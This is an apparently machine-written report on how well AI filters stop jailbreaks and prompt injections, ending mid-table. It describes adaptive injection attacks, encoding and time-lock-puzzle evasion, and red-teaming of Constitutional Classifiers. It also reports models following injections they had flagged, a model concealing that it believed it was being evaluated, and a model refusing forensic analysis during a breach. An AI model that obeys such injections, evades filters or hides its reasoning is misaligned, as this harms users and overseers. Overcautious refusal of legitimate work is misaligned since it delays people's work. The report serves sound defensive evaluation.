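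Azure's filter passed almost all the harmless prompts, but so would a filter that passed everything, and Azure's missed most of the jailbreaks. Amazon's must have blocked most of the harmless role-play prompts, which ask a model to act as a character or expert. This would annoy users of a general chatbot, but it might not matter to a recruiter, since few CVs ask the reader to play a role.

Enkrypt AI's product has the best combination of scores and speed in these results, but they should be treated with caution because Enkrypt AI chose the tests and compiled the set of long jailbreaks on which its product got a perfect score. Most of the other filters did badly on long prompts, and Kumar and colleagues point out that many filters stop reading after a limit such as 4,096 tokens. The limit can't fully explain the poor scores, because GPT-4o can read much longer prompts and also did badly.

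Moving the threshold on a single filter that makes both kinds of mistake can reduce missed attacks only by making the guardrail less useful or less convenient. The paper argues that this is true of any reduction in missed attacks, but some filters can offer a better compromise than others. Enkrypt AI's product was faster than Guardrails AI's and scored higher on all ten sets of prompts, so choosing between those two involved no trade-off on these tests. More reasoning didn't always improve safety. Mistral Large did worse with reasoning than with a detailed policy alone, both on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that sound alarming. When Gemini 2.0 Flash reasoned step by step, it detected more jailbreaks, but its score on the harmless prompts fell from 96% to 82%.

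Fomin's comparison is more useful for injections hidden in outside data, which are closer to the recruiter's problem. Meta's PromptGuard 2 detected 37% of these and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught almost every attack of any kind but flagged 82% of harmless prompts. Fomin's own probe, tested on datasets it had not trained on, detected 53% of the hidden injections and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. With PromptGuard 2's error rates, the recruiter would catch about four of the ten attacks and have 40 false alarms.

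More recent filters still have the problem. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three open guard models on 13 public datasets. They work for Microsoft, which sells Azure's filter, but they did not test that product.

| Guard model | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 49% | 6% |

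The datasets mix harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections, so part of the shortfall may come from attacks a model wasn't designed to catch. The averages are still far from the 95% and 1% in the imaginary example. At GPT-OSS-Safeguard's rates, the recruiter would catch five attacks and get about 600 false alarms.

Faulkner and colleagues also tried to find a filter's mistakes without having people read the inputs, since privacy rules may forbid that for documents such as CVs. They gave GPT-5.4 each input along with the filter's verdict, and asked whether the verdict was correct. For Granite Guardian, GPT-5.4 answered correctly 84% of the time, while trusting every verdict would have been right 58% of the time. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than the filter it was checking, so this result may mostly show that it would make a better filter, at a higher price. The gains were smaller for the two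 stronger guard models.

### Harm in the model's internal states

Some of the highest published scores belong to filters that read activations. Khatri, of the company Wrynx, and colleagues trained small classifiers on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 scores were 99% on the WildJailbreak dataset, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. The classifiers ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its output.

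The 99% figure on WildJailbreak covers only plain requests, because Khatri and colleagues left out the dataset's jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also trained and tested on parts of the same datasets, a method that Fomin found too generous. The 84% on AEGIS 2.0 is more informative, because it slightly exceeds the 82% reported for WildGuard, a separate guard model with seven billion parameters. This is good evidence that a model's activations contain a useful signal about openly harmful requests, and that reading it takes little compute. A recruiter can infer little from it about catching an instruction in a CV, because such an instruction may contain nothing harmful in itself.

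*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer approach, which turns activations into sentences that a person can read. It uses two copies of the model under study, training one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the activation contains. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

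Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December statement, that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text. But the company does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's main purpose also differs from the recruiter's, since it wants to catch misbehaviour that the model's written reasoning doesn't mention. The training method is another reason for caution, because it rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the activations and never directly checks whether the descriptions are true.

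## Testing a filter against people who adapt

Most published detection rates come from fixed lists of attacks, often written before the filter existed. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, so a filter that blocks 95% of the list may block far fewer of that attacker's attempts.

### Fifty attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gains by trying again. Suppose each attempt passes the filter with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n attempts passes is then $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for false alarms in a long document. If p is 5%, the attacker has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 50.

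Operators can limit the number of attempts. If the software closes an account after three blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has about a 14% chance of getting past the filter. With 17 accounts, the attacker gets 51 attempts and the chance is back to 93%, so bans help less when new accounts are easier to open. The recruiter has a natural rate limit because most applicants send one CV and never see its score. But anyone can buy access to a commercial filter, or download an open one, and practise on it without the recruiter's limits.

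Real attempts aren't independent either. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resubmitting a blocked CV doesn't help. In an extreme case, a filter might catch every attack of 19 kinds and miss every attack of a twentieth. It would detect 95% of an even mixture of all 20 kinds, but an attacker who knew only one of the 19 could fail 50 times out of 50. Someone who found the twentieth kind would succeed every time and could tell other people about it.

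### Injections from real websites

*BrowseSafe++*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity and two universities (2026), is the most detailed recent test of filters against injections. The researchers assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and the same page without it. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injection's wording and rewrote the rest of the page to protect people's privacy. Because both pages in a pair have the same subject and layout, a classifier can't do well just by recognising which dataset a page came from, the shortcut that Fomin found.

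The collection probably leaves out the best-hidden injections, because it includes only pages that earlier checks caught. The researchers started with pages that an existing classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 search patterns. They then asked three leading models twice each whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes.

Software can present a web page to a model in several ways. Chen and colleagues used the HTML source code, Markdown (a simplified text format), the accessibility tree (the outline that browsers provide for screen readers) and a screenshot. The table shows results on 18,350 test pages. Half the pages contain an injection, so the detection rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

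| Detector | Detection rate, HTML | False positives, HTML | False positives, Markdown | False positives, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 21.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 68.7% | 71.1% |

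GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score of the general-purpose models, but it flagged about one in seven harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer harmless pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages, including 18% of the harmless HTML pages. An operator would have to decide whether to count each refusal as a pass or a block.

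BrowseSafe-Guard is a small classifier trained on other pairs from the same collection, so it may do less well on pages from other sources. It costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. On Markdown, raising its threshold cut false positives to 0.9% but lowered its detection rate from about 94% to 84%.

The format also affects which attacks a filter catches. Detection of some kinds of injection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points on Markdown, while detection of blunt commands to ignore previous instructions fell by only 4 points. GPT-5.4 nano had an F1 score of 78% on its best text format and 38% on screenshots, so a recruiter who receives some CVs as text and others as scanned images needs separate results for each. Checking several formats catches more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B detected 74% of attacks in its best format and 88% in at least one of three.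 But an operator who blocks a page when any format triggers an alarm also gets the false alarms from every format.

### Flagging an injection and following it

Chen and colleagues then gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the pages with injections. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 74% of those, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8%, GPT-5.5 on 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

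These figures overstate the practical danger. The model that judged the results counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even a partial or unsuccessful one, and the prompt told the agents to finish everything without asking for confirmation. In a stricter test, unmodified injections achieved the attacker's whole goal in only about 2% of Claude Sonnet 5's tasks. Still, a supplier can't use a model's detection score as evidence that the model will resist injections while working. An operator who ran the detection test first and withheld every flagged page would have prevented most of the 11,035 cases, but would also have withheld the harmless pages behind the false alarms in the table.

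### Sixty-four attempts

For the stricter test, Chen and colleagues built an automated attacker that could revise an injection after seeing how the agent responded. It had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, starting with the original wording.

| Agent | Success with the original injection | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
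| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The fixed test doesn't even rank the agents correctly. Kimi K2 was among the best agents against the original injections but the worst against revised ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 in the fixed test but less than half as vulnerable in the adaptive one.

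Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer, which is all an applicant needs for a higher score, succeeded more often than attacks that had to make it take an action, such as altering data. The success rates were 41% versus 8% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 81% versus 29% for GPT-5.5.

The researchers also put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, a result a supplier could advertise. The last column below shows the expected results if each attempt had the same 1.37% chance of success as the first, independently of the others.

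| Attempts | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | With the filter, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 10% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 59% |

The attacker learned from its failures, so the independence formula greatly underestimates its success rate after eight attempts. With the filter in place, the attacker had succeeded on 69.6% of tasks after 16 attempts, but the next 48 attempts succeeded on only about half of the remaining tasks, which suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. The filter also flagged 6.9% of harmless pages and reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

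This attacker had more help than most real ones, because it could watch the agent respond and the researchers reset the system after each failure. An applicant who submits a CV and hears nothing for three weeks learns much less, unless they have practised on a similar system. Successful attacks may also be hard for users to notice. In 182 of the 194 that made the filtered agent change something, the agent also finished the user's task.

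Other defences have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, including filters, and beat most of them in over 90% of attempts.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has the strongest published results for a filter under sustained attack. Its Constitutional Classifiers target jailbreaks by users seeking detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids content about purifying restricted chemicals.

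A language model without refusal training writes requests covering each category in the constitution, then replies to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples to add variety, and a model generates more in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then fine-tunes classifiers on these examples and a pool of harmless text, which helps limit false alarms. The constitution doesn't fully determine how the classifiers behave, because they learn from examples and can misjudge new cases. But if a new danger appears, developers can add a category and generate training data for it without waiting to collect real attacks.

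One classifier checks the user's input. Another scores the reply after every token, and the software stops the reply when the score passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports achieved this, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. The testing also exposed a fault outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply.

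The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack in the 2025 study refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable commercially. A later version was practical to use, raising refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of an automated set of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the human attackers had not targeted this version.

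Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested both properties in the same system. Their classifier judges each reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless on their own. To save money, the system is a two-stage cascade like Google's, in which a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The software then combines the two scores:

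$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the table, a breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Breaches | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
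|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and reply checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one breach took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that made the system answer all eight questions. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the new system is harder to breach is therefore fairly weak, but it certainly uses less computation. False alarms affected at most about one request in 2,000, since that figure counts all refusals, including any that were justified.

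Outsiders have since done better than the paid participants. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. By its count, over 3,700 hours of human attacks had previously produced only one complete success. The automated attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries and sets off many alarms. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic, because checking one conversation at a time can't easily stop the attack.

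AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but finding them is taking experts longer for some models and some harms. When AISI compared two models released six months apart, a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find on the newer one.

### Why these classifiers did better

The results differ partly because the tests defined success differently. A person attacking Constitutional Classifiers had to get detailed answers to most of a set of questions, while an injection in a web page had to work only once. One breach in 198,000 attempts and 84% success within 64 attempts therefore measure different things.

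The harm is also narrower. Detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon are unacceptable whoever asks for them, so the classifier, unlike a filter for CVs, doesn't have to identify the source of an instruction. Few ordinary conversations involve anything close to this subject, so Anthropic can set a strict threshold without blocking many people. However, Sharma and colleagues found more false alarms on chemistry questions.

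Checking the output gives the filter another opportunity to catch an attack, because the attacker needs the forbidden information to appear in the reply. Sharma and colleagues measured this on a sample of prompts from the first round of attacks. With safety training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. An output check would help the recruiter much less, since a manipulated score of 9 out of 10 looks the same as a genuine one.

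Evading the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on the older system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Lower accuracy matters to someone who needs correct technical instructions, but an applicant who wants a high score doesn't need the model to reason well.

Anthropic also keeps changing the system in response to attacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher describes finding attacks on the classifiers, reporting them and working with the company on fixes. Another talk, *Safeguards in 2025+*, suggests that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard, and that it is more realistic to retrain a model quickly after someone finds one. An employer who installs a filter and leaves it unchanged for two years gets no benefit from this kind of updating.

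### Attacks outside the laboratory

OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks to LLM applications ranks prompt injection first, for the third year running. But prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). Cyber Security News reports that OWASP gave practitioners' votes about 75% of the weight and incident data about 25%. The data covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

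OWASP says fewer successful injections reach public databases because teams work hard to stop them. That may be true, but the numbers would look the same if attackers had easier methods, or if victims rarely noticed and reported injections, such as one that raises a CV's score by two points. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but not of how often attacks succeed.

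Most injections found on public websites are crude. Google searched for them using automated classification and human review, and many were harmless pranks. Its researchers saw few of the advanced techniques that security experts had published in 2025, but malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, SecurityWeek reports. The low success rates of the original injections in *BrowseSafe++* are consistent with most injections being crude.

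Crude attempts can still work, at least when the user is the attacker. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs left behind by criminals and other malicious users. The prompts were mostly simple, with no elaborate encoding, but most of these users still got the help they wanted. One model began to object only after it had built the attack tool. One user who was refused switched to an uncensored model. Talos studied people careless enough to leave logs, so more skilled attackers may be missing, and it uses "guardrails" to mean refusal training as well as separate filters. The analysis covers misuse of AI assistants and doesn't give a success rate for injections.

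Blocking too much also causes problems in practice. According to Cisco Talos, during a breach at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the incident response.

A test on recent real injections estimates how well a filter will handle the attempts that are common now, while an adaptive test estimates how it will handle a persistent attacker. Results from the first kind of test go out of date. In each quarter of 2026, Chen and colleagues found combinations of technique, position and goal that they had not seen before, and the total rose from 481 to 614 by September.

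### What a test report should contain

A fair report names the exact version of the filter, its threshold and the model it protects. It gives the detection rate and the false positive rate at that same threshold, with the number of inputs used to measure each. The harmless inputs should resemble the buyer's own and use the same file formats, and the attacks should include some that appeared after the filter's training data was collected. Testers should run the whole system, because a fault like the one that released 128 extra tokens won't show up in a test of the classifier alone.

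For the adaptive part of the test, readers need to know who the attackers were, what they knew about the filter, whether they could see its verdicts, and how long they spent. The report should define success and give the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, since a single figure doesn't show how quickly the rate rises with more attempts. It should also state whether successful attacks worked on other inputs, and whether rate limits and account bans were active during the test. If the supplier paid for the testing, the report should state whether the testers were free to publish a bad result.

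For the recruiter, an invented but adequate summary might be: "At a threshold of 0.8, version 4.2 flagged 9 of 1,000 past CVs. Five outside testers with their own copy of the filter spent 200 hours attacking it. They first succeeded after six hours, and the same text then raised the candidate's score for seven out of ten jobs." An employer could use those numbers to decide whether a person should also read the shortlisted CVs.

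## What can be proved about a filter

A test covers only the attacks that someone tried, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. A proof might therefore settle a supplier's claim that a filter never fails, or a critic's claim that every filter must fail. Researchers have proved results about whether a perfect filter can exist, how much computation a filter needs, and whether a given classifier blocks everything in one region of its internal space. Several of the assumptions behind these proofs don't hold for the recruiter's filter.

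### Exact guards

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies guards, its term for filters that read a model's output. In the paper's notation, a model G takes a prompt u and a seed r (the random numbers it uses to pick tokens) and returns an output G(u, r). A policy is a set B of forbidden outputs. A guard F is a program that reads the prompt and the output, always finishes, and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass.

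A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce, and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Either is easy alone, because a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes everything is permissive. An exact guard is both. For a model that can produce every finite string, Amer and colleagues prove that

$$\text{an exact guard exists}\iff B\text{ is decidable}$$

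One direction is immediate. If an algorithm can decide whether any output is forbidden, the guard can run that algorithm.

For the other direction, suppose there is an exact guard F. It takes a prompt as well as an output, so to decide whether a string w is forbidden, we first find a prompt π(w) that can produce w. A program can go through all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order, running the model on each, until the output is w. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. The verdict F(π(w), w) is then correct, since an exact guard makes no mistakes on outputs the model can produce. This works for every w, so B is decidable.

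If B is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could add a list of those outputs with the correct verdicts, and the patched guard would decide B, which is impossible. A sound guard must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive one must pass infinitely many forbidden outputs. This is still true if the guard is an LLM. If the guard makes random choices, some output will still get the wrong verdict at least half the time.

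A filter can always decide whether a text contains a listed phrase, but no filter can decide for every program whether it would ever delete a file. If we add a command to delete a file to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes the file exactly when the original one stops. A filter that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that lead their recipient to do harm, but only for a recipient that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say that this isn't a theorem about persuasion, and that an agent that reads documents doesn't automatically count as such a recipient.

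*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already used Rice's theorem to show that no filter can reliably judge programs by what they do. The later theorem covers every kind of policy and also shows when an exact guard exists.

### Length limits and average errors

Commercial models stop at a maximum length, so they can't produce every string and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Their possible outputs form a finite set, and every finite set is decidable. In principle, a table with a verdict for each output would be an exact guard. That table would have about $10^{4699}$ entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens. A much shorter program might give the same verdicts, but the theorem doesn't show whether one exists. Amer and colleagues prove only that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can construct the correct guard for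 every length limit.

The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, because the infinitely many errors could all fall on outputs that almost never occur. Let P be the probability distribution of outputs in ordinary use, and choose any small number δ. Some finite set U of outputs satisfies

$$P(U)>1-\delta$$

A guard that passes the permitted members of U and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks a permitted output with probability below δ. To build it, someone has to know which members of U are permitted.

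But attackers don't choose outputs according to P. Suppose a share α of uses come from attackers, each of those uses gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, whatever the guard's average error. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least £10,000, the loss averages at least £5 per use.

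Glukhov and colleagues also have a result for outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can encode its reply in any way the user asks, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. Any harmless-looking reply might then be a forbidden one in code. A filter that is given only the reply, and not which codes the user can read, has to permit everything or nothing. This is compatible with the exact guards for limited lengths, which rely on a fixed forbidden set, because the forbidden set here depends on what the user can decode.

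The assumption is demanding, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that models may not carry out every transformation correctly. Under the argument, every possible code is also a reason to block, however unlikely anyone is to be using it. Still, exact checks do have a real weakness. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a program that searched replies for known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. Although such a search shows exactly whether a reply contains a secret's characters, it can't establish whether the reply reveals the secret, because a model might write it in code.

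### From outputs to inputs

The recruiter's filter checks CVs before the model reads them, so a theorem about outputs applies only in part. Filtering inputs requires no assumption about what the model can produce, because applicants can send any text they like. By definition, an exact input filter exists if and only if the set of acceptable inputs is decidable. If the set is undecidable, the argument about patching a finite list of mistakes still applies.

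Undecidability still has to be proved for any particular set of inputs. Qiu and colleagues built an idealised transformer that can run any program in its prompt, and no algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether that transformer will ever produce a forbidden output. Glukhov and colleagues make a similar point about inputs that contain program-like instructions, where the filter may have to run the model to find out what happens.

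A deployed model always stops, so an operator can check a prompt by running the model on it. If a program can recognise forbidden replies, the operator can use it to inspect each reply and withhold the forbidden ones. The recruiter has no such program, because a manipulated score looks like a genuine one. Even an operator who has one must run the model in full before learning that a prompt was bad, so a filter is attractive mainly if it can predict the result with much less computation.

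### Filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter exists. They start with any model M that takes about t steps per token, and any source G of innocent prompts that are varied enough. They then construct an altered model M′ and an attacker G′, who can disguise a harmful request m as an ordinary prompt. M′ answers the disguised prompt almost exactly as M would answer m. For every filter F whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$,

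$$\big|\Pr[F\text{ blocks a prompt from }G'(m)]-\Pr[F\text{ blocks a prompt from }G]\big|\le\lambda^{-c}$$

Here ε is a constant between 0 and 1, c is a positive constant, and λ is the security parameter, which sets the size of the cryptographic problem. The right-hand side shrinks as λ grows, so the filter's detection rate for disguised requests is almost the same as its false positive rate. If it blocks 1% of innocent prompts, it catches about 1% of the disguised ones.

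The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that the sender can lock quickly but anyone else needs a long series of steps to open. Each step depends on the one before, so extra computers working in parallel don't help much. The 2025 proof uses the original version, which cryptographers proposed in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. Nobody has proved that this version has no shortcut, but decades of experience support the assumption that it has none. A large quantum computer would break it, though newer versions might survive.

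In the proof, the attacker hides the harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random noise. Writing varied prompts involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and the attacker uses the puzzle to make those choices, so the result reads like an ordinary prompt. M′ has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. If a fast filter could tell disguised prompts from innocent ones, it could also tell the puzzle from noise, which contradicts the assumption that no fast filter can do this.

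### A contrived model and a realistic gap

Ball and colleagues admit that M′ may behave in a contrived way. It has a special mode that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside them, and otherwise it almost always behaves like M. The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state explicitly in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a talk by Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, that the theorem doesn't show an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. The notes are a better guide than Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which gives a much broader reading in which the result should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

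Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. People had regarded a flaw in Ethereum contracts as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The published version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds a better argument. A regulator who can't inspect a company's model needs a filter that works for any model, and one counterexample is enough to show that no fast filter does. This matters less to the recruiter, who worries about applicants and has little reason to suspect that the supplier built in a secret puzzle-solving mode.

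Their claim that filters are much weaker than models is realistic. They point out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and that larger guards would add delay and cost. But the theorem requires a particular kind of gap. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took far fewer than a million. It wouldn't cover a guard one hundredth of the model's size, which would take about ten billion steps. The theorem doesn't give a value for ε, so it can't be used to show that a particular commercial filter is too small.

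The 2026 version also reports experiments with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them as written and between 66% and 88% after simple encoding, depending on the code. ShieldGemma let through 79% as written and between 78% and 92% when encoded. These results support the idea that a small filter can miss text that a larger model could decode. They don't test the theorem's stronger claim, because the disguised prompts in the proof look ordinary and encoded text usually doesn't. A filter could block any text it can't read, though this would cause some false alarms.

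### Intelligence and judgement

From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. This is partly a criticism of a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard AI agents with an AI that explains the world but pursues no goals. If the guardrail is weaker than the agent, the theorem applies. If it is equally capable, Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that an equally powerful filter would be just as hard to align, although the theorem doesn't rule one out.

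A guardrail can help even if it is only as capable as the model it protects, because judging a request and carrying it out are different jobs. In *BrowseSafe++*, models often followed injections on pages that they had flagged in a separate test, so a second copy of the model that only judged pages could have prevented many of those failures. The comparison used one fixed set of injections, so it doesn't show that a second copy could resist an adaptive attacker.

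The proofs also don't show that judgement inside the model would succeed. An October 2025 attack inspired by this work used encoded requests against Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta Magazine describes the result as a failure of the filters around the models, while Ball and colleagues describe it as a failure of safeguards inside them. If Ball and colleagues are right, judgement inside the model didn't help in that case.

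A filter might also rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it, which could destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails too, but only for kinds of edit that a suitable hidden watermark can survive. Nobody has a watermark that provably survives all rewording, so the proof doesn't rule out thorough rewriting as a defence, although such rewriting might change what an honest user asked for.

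Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters is stronger in one respect, because it covers filters that run for longer than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this filter receives both the prompt and the result, while the measure of harm depends on the result alone. The filter still fails because working out the harm takes far more computation than it can do. Ball and colleagues' example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

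The published version drops the claim about judgement from its title and abstract and keeps it in an appendix. Its new conclusion is that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. This also goes further than the proof, which doesn't show that a filter with a tenth of the model's resources must fail, or that one with equal resources would work. The proof does support a warning to anyone who wants one low-resource filter to protect against every possible model.

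### Certificates for a classifier

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to prove something about particular filters rather than all filters. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect harmful text, and checked them on toxic language.

A classifier's final-layer activations for a text give a point in a space with many dimensions. Kezins and colleagues collected the points for 10,000 texts labelled harmful and drew a box around them, rotated to fit closely. The box is the region they wanted to certify. For a point x, the classifier's score is

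$$f(x)=\sigma(w^{\top}x+b)$$

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. Since σ always increases, the lowest score in the box occurs where $w^{\top}x+b$ is smallest. Each coordinate contributes separately, so the lowest total comes from choosing the worse end of each side. If side i of the box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, that total is

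$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b$$

If the score at the worst corner, $\sigma(z_{\min})$, is above the threshold, that proves the classifier blocks every point in the box. For example, suppose a two-dimensional classifier has weights 2 and −1, b is zero, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 4 in the second. The worst corner is (1, 4), where the total is −2 and the score is about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier doesn't block that corner.

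Kezins and colleagues found holes in all three classifiers, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones, and even after they lowered the thresholds for BERT and GPT-2. But a hole is a point in the internal space, and they had no way to turn it back into text. A box drawn around scattered points also contains a lot of empty space, so its worst corner may not correspond to any sentence.

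They therefore looked at the scores of the harmful texts themselves and found some far below the thresholds, which confirms that the classifiers make real mistakes. The single box could never have been certified, because it contained texts that the classifier already missed. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed those mistakes without any geometry.

They also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clouds fitted to the points, and calculated the share of each cloud that the classifier would block, which they call certified coverage.

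| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful texts | Caught in a test of 100 harmful texts | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86 | 55% |
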